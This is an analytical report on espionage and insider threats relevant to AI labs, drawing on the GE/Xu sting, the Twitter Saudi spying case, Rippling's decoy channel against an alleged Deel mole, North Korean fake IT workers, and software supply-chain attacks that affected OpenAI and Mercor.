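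The FBI had never intended to let Hua go back to China. Hua told Xu that his boss was sending him to France instead. The FBI doubted that France would arrest a Chinese officer, but Belgium was willing to. Xu flew to Amsterdam and wanted to meet there, saying that an unapproved trip to another country would get him into serious trouble. Hua replied that his boss expected him at an Easter lunch in Brussels. Xu gave in, and on 1 April Belgian police arrested him and a colleague near the coffee shop where Hua was due to meet them. The police found blank memory cards and $7,000 in cash. Soon afterwards, someone remotely wiped one of the men's phones.

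### Why GE's cooperation mattered

The FBI needed GE's help to make the bait, because it took an engineer to know which details would look valuable to another engineer without revealing anything sensitive. Benjamin Glassman, then the US Attorney in Cincinnati, told WCPO that GE's experts approved every document and message in advance. GE also had to avoid revealing that Hua was already on unpaid leave, because Xu would have had no use for a man without access. If GE had fired Hua in November, Xu would probably have moved on to another engineer.

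Helping in this way is risky for a company, because a foreign officer stays in touch with its employee for months and a trial may bring bad publicity. But GE learned what the other side wanted, because Xu's requests amounted to a list of gaps in Chinese engineers' knowledge. OpenAI did not call the FBI when it found an intruder in its forum in 2023, and so gave up any chance of learning this sort of thing.

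GE fired Hua after several months of leave, and he drove briefly for Uber Eats before finding work outside his speciality. He blames himself for accepting the invitation without consulting anyone. GE had good grounds to dismiss him because he had hidden the trip and then lied about it, but colleagues who had made a similar mistake may have concluded that saying nothing was safer. A lab could reduce that problem by promising more lenient treatment to staff who come forward before anyone questions them.

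### Conviction, sentence and release

In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. The altered documents did not weaken the case, because neither attempt nor conspiracy requires a real secret. Prosecutors also easily linked Xu to a government, the element on which the espionage case against Ding failed. Xu's lawyers argued that he was arranging academic exchanges and that the FBI had tricked him, and China said the charges were "made out of thin air".

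Xu received 20 years in prison in November 2022. At sentencing, the judge estimated that he had intended to cost GE about $50 million. That figure assumed a copied engine would take only 1 percent of the relevant business for one year.

The Sixth Circuit upheld Xu's conviction and sentence on 30 August 2024. Less than three months later, President Biden granted clemency to Xu and Ji as part of an exchange for three Americans held in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). The deal was reportedly months in the making (BBC, *US and China swap three prisoners each in exchange*), so the two governments may already have been discussing it when the court ruled. Xu had spent about six and a half years in custody. Other officers may now be less afraid of a long American sentence, although the arrest exposed a five-year Chinese operation.

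### Recruiting through job adverts

Xu's method required a university, a hotel and a lot of travel, but Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, did much of the same work from a computer. After he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 as a doctoral student in public policy, people claiming to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He later realized that at least four of them were intelligence operatives, and he kept working for them.

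According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo accepted as true, one of the operatives told him in 2018 to set up a fake consultancy and advertise jobs. He gave it the name of a real American firm and received more than 400 CVs. By his account, 90 percent were from US military and government staff with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, which kept suggesting people like those he had already contacted. He told investigators that checking the suggestions felt almost like an addiction.

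Yeo's contacts advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether he and the target got on. He recruited at least three Americans to write reports for what he said were clients in Asia. One, an army officer at the Pentagon, had told Yeo that he was traumatised by his tours in Afghanistan. Yeo paid him at least $2,000 for a paper on how the American withdrawal would affect China. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States to ask the officer for classified information, but authorities arrested him before he could. He pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal foreign agent and was sentenced to 14 months in prison (Justice Department, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*).

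Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* that MI5 had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. Two years later he said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covered spies from any country and the second included approaches made outside networking sites. Neither figure measures how many people agreed to help.

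In November 2025 MI5 named two LinkedIn profiles, "Amanda Qiu" and "Shirly Shen", as fronts for espionage. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* reported that Chinese diplomats called the allegations "pure fabrication". In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint bulletin on false recruiters. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls the bulletin the first of its kind and says the adverts number in the thousands.

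The Five Eyes bulletin *Safeguarding our secrets* describes recruitment stages that closely match what Yeo did. A recruiter advertises for an analyst, ranks the applicants by their likely access, and commissions a harmless trial report. The client then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. The agencies list warning signs such as an "expert" post that requires little experience, a company with no physical address, and payment from a stranger's account.

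Also in June 2026, the Justice Department seized 13 websites of supposed consultancies that had allegedly recruited Americans with access to sensitive information since November 2023. The allegations come from an FBI affidavit and have not been tested at trial, and the people behind the sites denied that any foreign government was involved. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that many of the staff photographs on the sites were AI-generated or taken from real people without their knowledge. The operation advertised on Wellfound, a job site popular with technology start-ups, although its targets were mostly government and military staff.

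Reporters who had investigated China's treatment of its critics abroad got similar offers. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" of a Singapore consultancy who offered $300 an article. When he moved to WhatsApp, his account showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name. A second supposed consultant sent a link that resembled ones used in earlier phishing attacks. An offer of paid work can therefore be a first step in recruiting someone or a way to deliver malware, a tactic North Korean hackers have also used.

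FBI officials say companies are targets too. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said in a March 2026 FBI video that recruiters using AI-generated identities first commission research papers and later ask for classified or proprietary information.

### What makes people agree

Writers on espionage often sort spies' motives under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego, and commonly add grievance and divided loyalty. Motives are hard to establish because few spies have only one, and most of the evidence comes from spies explaining themselves after being caught.

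Nearly every case involves payment, but the sums are small. Xu and his boss paid Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, $5,000 plus airfare to give a talk in Nanjing. Gau later pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a licence. Yeo paid a State Department employee $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a cabinet member. Such amounts matter to someone in financial trouble, as two of Yeo's three recruits were. They would be unlikely to tempt a well-paid AI researcher, who might be more interested in funding for a company.

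The evidence for grievance is weaker. The State Department employee told Yeo that he was dissatisfied at work, and Yeo's handlers thought dissatisfaction was worth asking about. The FBI had Hua mention layoffs, evidently because it thought an employee worried about losing his job would make a believable recruit.

Hua's own account is good evidence that ego was a motive, though the word seems harsh for an engineer who was pleased that a university wanted to hear about his work. He also valued recognition from the country where he grew up. Gaylord said that Chinese recruiters tell Chinese Americans there is no conflict between being American and helping China compete. But someone can feel attached to two countries without betraying either, and Hua's refusal to discuss GE's designs shows that such an appeal may only partly succeed.

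Ideology explains little about the Xu and Yeo cases. None of the engineers in Xu's case is known to have acted from political conviction, and Yeo's recruits did not know they were writing for China. Ideology matters more in older government cases such as Ana Montes's.

Xu made use of his targets' relatives in China, though the known examples involve no explicit threats. An engineer at the aircraft company Fokker accepted an invitation after Xu arranged to help his parents, who had lost their home to a development project. In his first email to an IT specialist at Boeing, Xu began by saying he had been in touch with the man's father, a Chinese academic. The specialist later broke off contact when he realised that Xu was not really interested in his expertise. An official who can help someone's parents can presumably also make life difficult for them, and the target may understand this without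 being told. This pressure is hard for a lab to counter because it can't protect people in another country, but it can make sure that an employee who reports such a message does not come under suspicion for having relatives there.

A first favour can also give a recruiter a means of coercion. The State Department employee worried that he would lose his pension if his employer found out about the report he had written for Yeo. Yeo is not known to have exploited that fear, but he could have used it to pressure the man. The clearest pressure in the GE case came from the FBI, which Hua agreed to help in order to avoid prosecution.

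### Why AI researchers are easy to approach

The public profiles that help attackers write convincing phishing emails to AI researchers are just as useful to intelligence recruiters. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, report that before his arrest Abdulrahman Alfozan had talked about his career on a podcast and been invited to speak at Stanford. Neither is evidence that anybody recruited him, and thousands of engineers have similar histories.

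Researchers are also used to offers like Xu's, because they travel to conferences and strangers invite them to speak or advise start-ups. McCallum said in 2023 that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese companies consider or attempt to gain access to sensitive British technology through investment. Chinese talent programmes, one of which Ding applied to, give researchers another reason to visit. In 2019 some 600 recruits of the best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Program, worked for American companies, according to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025). The visits let an intelligence officer meet many specialists easily, though taking part does not make someone a thief.

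The early steps of the recruitment cycle are more dangerous for an AI lab than they were for GE. Nobody can explain how to build a jet engine fan in an hour's lecture, so Xu eventually had to ask for files, which the FBI could alter and track. An AI researcher who says too much while answering questions after a talk could give away an important insight before anyone asks for a document.

Public evidence of such approaches to AI staff is still limited. In a private hotel room, Yeo's handlers asked him for non-public information about artificial intelligence, but none of the three recruits in his plea worked on AI. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The Times named China,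 Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that Big Tech is now a target "in the same way" as countries. These warnings are credible, but no public prosecution has yet shown an intelligence officer recruiting a frontier lab's researcher step by step, as Xu tried to do at GE.

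Hua decided not to ask GE for permission because he expected a refusal, so the company lost its best chance to hear about the invitation. A lab that answered such requests within a few days, and approved the harmless ones, would hear about more invitations. Its security staff could then check who was paying for the trip and lend the speaker a clean laptop.

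## Two companies that found a spy on their staff: Twitter and Rippling

If a company never learns that someone tried to recruit one of its employees as a spy, it has to find the spy later, from what the employee does at work. In December 2015 Twitter questioned an engineer about looking up users' private data, and he fled to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2025 Rippling, an American payroll software firm, suspected an employee in Dublin of spying for a competitor and set a trap before confronting him. A jury has convicted one man in the Twitter case, while Rippling's claims are still before the courts.

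### How Saudi contacts reached two Twitter employees

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 to build its business in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so dealing with prominent Saudis was part of his job, and nobody needed a cover story to approach him. In April 2014, a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked for help verifying a news personality's account as genuine. A business council then asked him to arrange an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors in June included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now the crown prince.

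The two men met again in London that December, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a popular anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption, according to the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), which reprints the lower courts' rulings. About a week later Abouammo began viewing the account's private details, which he did on seven days. He also looked up a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official.

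In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. He sent another $200,000 in two payments after Abouammo left Twitter that May. Twitter required staff to report and return any gift worth more than $100, but the rule depended on the recipient's honesty.

Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running and was looking for work in Saudi Arabia. No jury has considered the case against Alzabarah, which comes mainly from FBI agent Letitia Wu's sworn 2019 *Criminal Complaint*. It alleges that in May 2015 he flew to Washington for less than 12 hours, telling his wife that the office of a Saudi royal had asked him to come. Within a week of his return, he began looking up users. By 18 November he had opened the private data of more than 6,000 people, about 5,700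 of them in June. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of the accounts.

Alzabarah seems to have wanted a career more than a bribe. In notes the FBI recovered, he asked whether a Saudi reward for information about terrorism might apply "to us" and wrote that he wanted a permanent position that "secures my future and my family's".

The evidence that he passed the data on is fairly direct. On the day he looked up four users, Binasaker saved a note about the same four, which included a login time later than anything Twitter had officially given the Saudi police. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo passed data on, because Abouammo and Binasaker used an encrypted messaging app and investigators never recovered the messages. The jury had to infer that he did from the timing of the calls, look-ups and payments.

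Some of the accounts may have been real security concerns, since one had posted pictures of a homemade bomb. Others belonged to critics of the government. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals court's summary of her testimony does not link his arrest to either employee's searches.

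### Why they could see users' data

Both men used an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which displayed a user's email address, phone number and IP address. Twitter had given it to Abouammo's team so that they could assess requests for verification and complaints about impostors. But Abouammo could not approve such requests himself. He passed them to other staff, who could have checked the private details without him seeing them. Courthouse News reported that a witness at his trial said only customer support and "trust and safety" staff had regular reason to use the tool.

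Alzabarah had even less need for it, because his job as a site engineer did not involve individual accounts. Site engineers often have wide access because they must fix problems anywhere in the system. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access, a permission left over from earlier rules.

Twitter's systems recorded the look-ups, and prosecutors later used the records. Somebody reading them at the time should have noticed Alzabarah, who had opened no user's data for almost three months and then opened thousands of users' data in a few weeks. Abouammo would have been much harder to spot, because a spy's few searches are easy to miss if staff often look up famous accounts out of curiosity. His lawyer told the jury that many other employees had looked at @mujtahidd, some without a good reason. Removing access from people who don't need it would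 have stopped both men.

According to Wu's complaint, Twitter did this after December 2015. But Peiter Zatko, who led security at the company from 2020 to 2022, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that about half its staff still had access to live systems and user data, and that insider threats were "virtually unmonitored".

### The warning and the flight

Twitter seems to have learned about Alzabarah from a tip. The New York Times reported in 2018 that someone had warned the company in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed him. Managers questioned him on 2 December. He admitted opening the accounts and said he had been curious, according to Security Boulevard's *Saudi Arabia Pays Twitter Insiders $300K for Account Info* (2019). The company took his laptop, put him on leave and escorted him out of the building.

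BuzzFeed News, drawing on the complaint, reports that Alzabarah phoned an associate at 5:17 that afternoon, who picked him up two hours later. They called Binasaker three times and then the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, who phoned back shortly after midnight. Early the next morning Alzabarah boarded a plane with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email on the way, the Department of Justice says, and later worked for the crown prince's foundation.

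The FBI had Alzabarah under surveillance at the time. A lawyer for Abouammo told the jury that the people the government really wanted were missing because officials "messed up", Courthouse News reported. The criticism has some merit, but agents can follow a person on less evidence than they need to make an arrest, and prosecutors did not publicly charge Alzabarah until 2019. It is unclear whether Twitter told the FBI when it was going to question him.

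Few people inside Twitter heard what had happened. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that the company's general counsel had described the affair and added, "You can never talk about it." The secrecy may have protected the investigation, but it kept other staff who dealt with governments from learning from the case. One of Abouammo's former colleagues said nobody had told the team to expect approaches.

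Twitter also told affected users little. In February 2016 it told Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, that a "bug" had exposed his email address and phone number to another account. He later sued the company for negligence. An appeals court threw out the case because he had "reason to discover" his claims by 2016 but waited until 2019 to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024).

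### Abouammo's trial and appeals

FBI agents visited Abouammo in Seattle in October 2018, on the day the Times published its article. He told them the watch was "plasticky" and worth about $500, and that Binasaker had paid him for consulting after he left Twitter. When they asked for paperwork, he went upstairs and about half an hour later emailed them an invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

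In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker was not a foreign official because he held no public office. The Ninth Circuit ruled in December 2024 that the law also covers anyone who agrees to act under a foreign *government's* direction, and found ample evidence of such an agreement. The ruling makes it harder for a state to avoid the law by working through a charity or a prince's private adviser. The court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*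 (2024).

Abouammo left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying a record, because he had made the invoice in Seattle but prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco (Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling left his other convictions in place and returned the case to the Ninth Circuit.

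### Rippling's decoy channel

Rippling also learned of its leak from outside. In February 2025, a reporter working on a story about its competitor Deel contacted Rippling and turned out to have internal messages from its Slack, a workplace chat program with channels for different subjects. FindLaw reports that Rippling identified search terms the leaked messages had in common and found one employee who had made many suspicious searches. He was Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin.

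Rippling's lawsuit, filed that March, alleges that O'Brien began previewing Slack channels in November 2024 at a rate "orders of magnitude greater than he had before". The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole* reports that he allegedly opened channels about competitors more than 450 times. Entrepreneur adds that he allegedly searched for "Deel" about 23 times a day over four months. A payroll manager had little reason to read sales discussions, but O'Brien evidently had access to them.

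The searches suggested what O'Brien was collecting but not whom it was for. He might have been curious or preparing to change jobs. To find out, Rippling's lawyers sent Deel a letter mentioning a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implying that its contents would embarrass Deel. The channel was empty and nobody had ever used it. Rippling says the letter went to only three people: Deel's head of US legal affairs, an outside lawyer, and Deel's chairman, who is the father of its chief executive. Rippling says that within hours O'Brien searched for the channel for the first time.

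O'Brien had no obvious way to learn that name at work. If Rippling's own staff kept quiet, he must have heard it from someone who had seen the letter or been told about it. Rippling said this proved that Deel's top executives or lawyers "were running the covert espionage operation". The test could not prove that much. O'Brien's search was strong evidence that information had passed to him from Deel's side, but it could not show who had recruited him, how many people had relayed the name, or whether anyone had paid him.

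### O'Brien's confession and Deel's denial

O'Brien described his recruitment and pay in a sworn statement that became public in the Irish High Court on 2 April 2025. He said he had interviewed unsuccessfully for a job at Deel in March 2024, The Currency reported. That September he was planning to leave Rippling to work on his own consultancy, and discussed this with Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz. According to Reuters, O'Brien said Bouaziz suggested that he stay and spy for Deel instead, for about €5,000 a month. Echo Live's *Judge satisfied with letter from law firm explaining 'no knowledge' of surveillance* gives the figure as €5,500.

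O'Brien said he had passed "a lot" of confidential information to Bouaziz. He also alleged that after the arrangement came to light, Deel's lawyers told him to make false statements to Ireland's central bank and the High Court, according to The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025).

Deel denies the allegations. It claims that O'Brien was a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's business practices, and that Rippling pressured him into telling a false story. Rippling denies this. O'Brien had something to gain by confessing, because he began cooperating only after Rippling had caught and sued him. That weakens the usual reason to believe a confession, which is that it harms the person making it. The decoy supports his account of contact with Deel, because even a whistleblower would have needed somebody on Deel's side to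 tell him about the channel. It doesn't settle what he and Deel were doing together, since a whistleblower might also talk to a rival.

O'Brien declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly by citing his right not to incriminate himself. In July 2026 Deel asked the court to bar his testimony. Judge Charles Breyer refused on 25 September, according to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026). Deel had turned down assurances from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would stop invoking that right.

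Breyer also declined to reconsider his February ruling that Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims could go ahead. He sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration but let Deel pursue some false advertising claims. None of these rulings decides whether Deel spied on Rippling.

### What a decoy can and cannot tell a company

Rippling's decoy worked because the company already had a suspect and a good idea of who was receiving the information, so it could put the name where only the suspected recipient would see it and watch whether it came back to Rippling. Twitter had a suspect in December 2015 but no comparable way to feed a name to Binasaker without alerting him. A lab that knows only that something has leaked can give slightly different versions of a document to different groups and see which version leaks. But that takes time, and it only helps if the lab eventually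 sees the leaked copy.

A suspect may still be a spy even if nobody touches the decoy. O'Brien allegedly searched for an unusual name in a system that recorded his searches, on the same day he could have heard the name. A trained intelligence officer would probably tell a source to wait, or never to search for anything by name. A lab that took an untouched decoy as a good sign might stop watching someone it had rightly suspected.

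Innocent employees can also fall for a decoy. If anyone at Rippling had mentioned "d-defectors" to a colleague, a curious person could have looked for it, so very few people should know about a decoy. A decoy that appears to reveal wrongdoing will also attract people who worry about wrongdoing. At an AI lab, the person who opens a file about hidden test results may be a safety researcher with a legitimate concern. A decoy about something commercially valuable but dull, such as a supplier contract, would be less likely to catch an innocent employee.

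Decoys can also damage trust. Staff who learn that their employer plants false material may start to doubt real documents, and may hesitate to open a strange file that they ought to report. Rippling used one decoy to test one suspicion, which is easier to defend than planting decoys across a company to see who responds. Rippling also misled a competitor's lawyers in writing, a step most companies would want their own lawyers to approve first.

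The search records were more useful than the decoy because they first led Rippling to O'Brien. Such records are most useful when a company compares employees with their own past behaviour and with colleagues in the same job, because a sales manager might have good reason to search for "Deel" 23 times a day. They cover only activity on the company's systems, so they would not have revealed the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

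### Confronting a suspect

Once a company questions a suspected insider, that person knows what it suspects and can warn others, destroy evidence or leave. Twitter did well to take Alzabarah's work laptop immediately, because the FBI later found messages on it to his wife explaining his trip to Washington. Google left Ding's laptop usable overnight, and he deleted thousands of files.

Evidence on personal phones is harder to secure because an employer can't simply take them. Rippling obtained an Irish court order to preserve the information on O'Brien's phone before confronting him at the Dublin office. When a lawyer served the order, O'Brien allegedly lied about where the phone was and locked himself in a bathroom, "seemingly to delete evidence", according to the lawsuit as quoted by HR Dive. Such an order lets a court punish someone who destroys evidence, but it doesn't stop them from destroying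 it. Companies therefore need to copy their own search records, messages and door logs before the interview, while the suspect has no reason to interfere.

Rippling could rely on civil courts because its opponent was a company it could sue. Twitter's opponent was allegedly a foreign government, and its suspect, a citizen of that country, could leave within hours. Only the authorities could have stopped him, so a lab that sees signs of foreign state involvement should call them before interviewing the suspect and agree with them on when to do it.

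The authorities may ask the company to wait while they build a case or watch the suspect's contacts. At Twitter, waiting would have been hard to justify if Alzabarah kept his access, because any further search could have exposed a dissident to arrest. A company in that position could cut off the suspect's access without alerting him by withdrawing the tool from everyone who doesn't need it and calling this routine maintenance. GE used a similar pretext when it collected Hua's laptop along with those of his colleagues.

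## North Korean job applicants, fake recruiters and attacks through AI suppliers

North Korean workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen identities, unlike Abouammo, Alzabarah and O'Brien, who got their jobs under their own names. The workers do this mainly to earn money for their government. North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters or business contacts to get software developers to install malware. These attacks can harm an AI lab even if the hackers never contact its staff, because labs depend on software and services that other people provide.

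### From a stolen identity to a wage

American sanctions bar companies from employing people in North Korea, so applicants there need somebody else's identity. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to workers who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. He received five years in prison. Because the name belongs to a real person, a background check may find nothing wrong with it. Applicants still have to get through a video interview, and Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reported that many use AI to disguise their voice or face.

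The company then sends a work laptop to the address the new employee gave as home, which belongs to a helper in the United States. The helper plugs the laptop in and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection appears to come from an American house. Some helpers host many machines in what prosecutors call "laptop farms". The Justice Department said that in one operation, investigators searched 29 known or suspected farms across 16 states and seized about 200 computers.

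Most of these workers do the job they were hired for. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) explains that they work at night to match American office hours, from North Korea or just across the border in China. They hand much of their pay to the North Korean government, which uses such schemes to fund its weapons and other priorities, according to the Justice Department.

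Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans, helped workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies using at least 80 stolen identities. The scheme brought in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. ITPro's *North Korean IT workers* cites an official figure of more than 300 affected companies and $17 million. Both sets of figures average between $50,000 and $60,000 a company. Most American software engineers earn more than that in a year, so many of the jobs probably ended within months.

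The defendants in these cases are helpers and identity brokers, because US prosecutors can't reach the workers themselves. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince were each sentenced to 18 months in prison. They were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

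Prosecutors seldom name the companies that hired North Korean workers, so it is unclear whether any were frontier AI labs. The main aim seems to be money, but a worker hired by a lab would answer to the North Korean government, which could also tell them to copy files.

### What KnowBe4's checks missed

KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to resist social engineering, hired a North Korean fake IT worker in July 2024 as a senior software engineer on an internal AI team. "Do we have egg on our face? Yes," its founder wrote in KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake IT Worker FAQ* (2024). The company had interviewed the applicant four times by video, checked that he matched the photo on his application, verified his references and run a background check, which came back clean.

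None of these checks established that the man on the screen was the person he claimed to be. He had supplied the photo himself, and it was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check confirmed only that the real American whose name he was using had a clean record. KnowBe4 later found that the names he used were inconsistent and that it might not have vetted his references properly.

At 9:55 p.m. on 15 July, the security software on his work laptop began alerting KnowBe4's security team to malware, which he had downloaded using a Raspberry Pi, a miniature computer. He told the team he was following a guide to fix a slow router. He said he couldn't take a call, then stopped replying. About 25 minutes after the first alert, the team cut off the laptop. KnowBe4 says it lost no data, which is plausible because he had so little time and the company gives new employees no access to its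 live systems.

KnowBe4 admitted in *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* that it had been lucky in some ways. The fake employee it hired gave himself away by loading malware as soon as his laptop arrived. If he had just written code and collected his pay, anti-malware software would have had little to detect. Google's monitoring missed Ding for a year because he appeared to be taking notes. KnowBe4 thinks thousands of organisations have probably hired such workers, but it also sells protection against them.

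### Meeting new staff before trusting them

A lab can stop most of these applicants by asking them to come to an office, show an identity document and collect their laptop, which a worker in North Korea can't do. A gang could send a stand-in who passes the laptop to a helper, so the manager also needs to check that the person who came in is the one who appears at meetings.

If the company controls the laptop, it can look for remote-control programs and connections from unexpected places. This works less well if the helper attaches a device that relays the screen and keyboard, because the laptop then runs no unusual program. KnowBe4 also recommends treating a request to send the laptop somewhere other than the employee's home as a warning sign, and checking for this takes almost no effort.

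KnowBe4's limits on new employees' access protected it, but companies usually lift such limits after a few weeks or months. By then, a fake worker who is good at the job would have earned colleagues' trust. A lab would be safer if it widened access only when a task required it, rather than at the end of a trial period.

A fake worker would probably find it harder to get hired as a researcher at a lab than to get a job with one of its contractors. The lab can easily check a researcher's past work and colleagues, but it may never meet a contractor's staff, who often work remotely.

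### The fake founder who deceived a developer

A recruiter has a good excuse to ask a software developer to run unfamiliar code, because applicants expect a coding test. A business contact can use a video call that seems to need a software update. In March 2026 a contact of this kind deceived Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, a free software library that other programs use to send requests over the web. (The library has no connection with the news site of the same name.)

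The attackers spent about two weeks on Saayman, who said they had tailored the approach "specifically to me", according to The Hacker News (2026). Solar Designer (2026) copied his account to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, its LinkedIn posts and profiles of its supposed staff. The attackers then held a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending. A message said something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

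They used his account to publish two infected versions of the library on 31 March. A security key does not protect against malware of this kind. Outsiders noticed within about an hour, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete their warnings. Another developer on the project contacted the site that distributes the library, which removed both versions less than three hours after the first appeared.

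Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attributed the attack to a group Google calls UNC1069, which they describe as financially motivated and linked to North Korea. Their evidence is that the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and that some of the internet infrastructure overlapped with that of its earlier attacks. Larsen also wrote that the fake meeting closely resembled the group's earlier approaches to cryptocurrency founders and developers.

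### How infected software reached OpenAI

Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, because the attacker reaches victims through something they already use. The attackers infected two release lines of the Axios library that together normally had more than 180 million downloads a week, so they didn't need to choose OpenAI as a target or even know that it used the library.

| Incident | How it began | Who was responsible | What it reached |
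|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing by text message | OpenAI named nobody | Contact details of some OpenAI customers |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A badly configured automated process | TeamPCP, a hacking group | Mercor, and possibly labs' data held there |
| Axios library, March 2026 | A fake business contact | A North Korean group, according to Google | An OpenAI process for signing apps |
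| TanStack, May 2026 | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI named nobody | Two OpenAI employees' devices |
| Cathedral's test, October 2026 | Flaws in commercial software | A security start-up | Anthropic's meeting records, pay details and Slack messages |

An automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded the infected Axios library. Signing relies on a digital certificate that assures users an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief who copied the certificate could make malware look like ChatGPT. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded from the order of the steps in the process that the malware had probably not copied the certificate. OpenAI replaced it anyway and reported no sign that anyone had accessed user data or the company's intellectual property.

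Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed a second infection, this time on two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware came through TanStack, another widely used library, and stole a limited amount of login material from internal code repositories the two could open. Those repositories included signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. It said it found no stolen code or customer data, and no misuse of the logins. An outside forensics firm helped with both investigations, but the conclusions are OpenAI's.

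The TanStack attack came closer to what a spy would want. The attackers gained access to internal source code repositories through two ordinary employees' computers. The malware took logins, but it might have taken code instead.

### The theft from Mercor

Labs also send their own information to suppliers. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the hacking group TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to steal logins.

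According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, TeamPCP first broke into a security scanning tool through a badly configured automated process and found there the token it needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM. Nobody seems to have been tricked in this attack. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that it affected more than 2,500 organisations.

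The Mercor theft happened within days of the North Korean attack on the Axios library, and the two are easy to confuse. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* mentions North Korea-linked hackers in the same item as Mercor, but Larsen and colleagues treat TeamPCP as a separate group and do not link it to North Korea.

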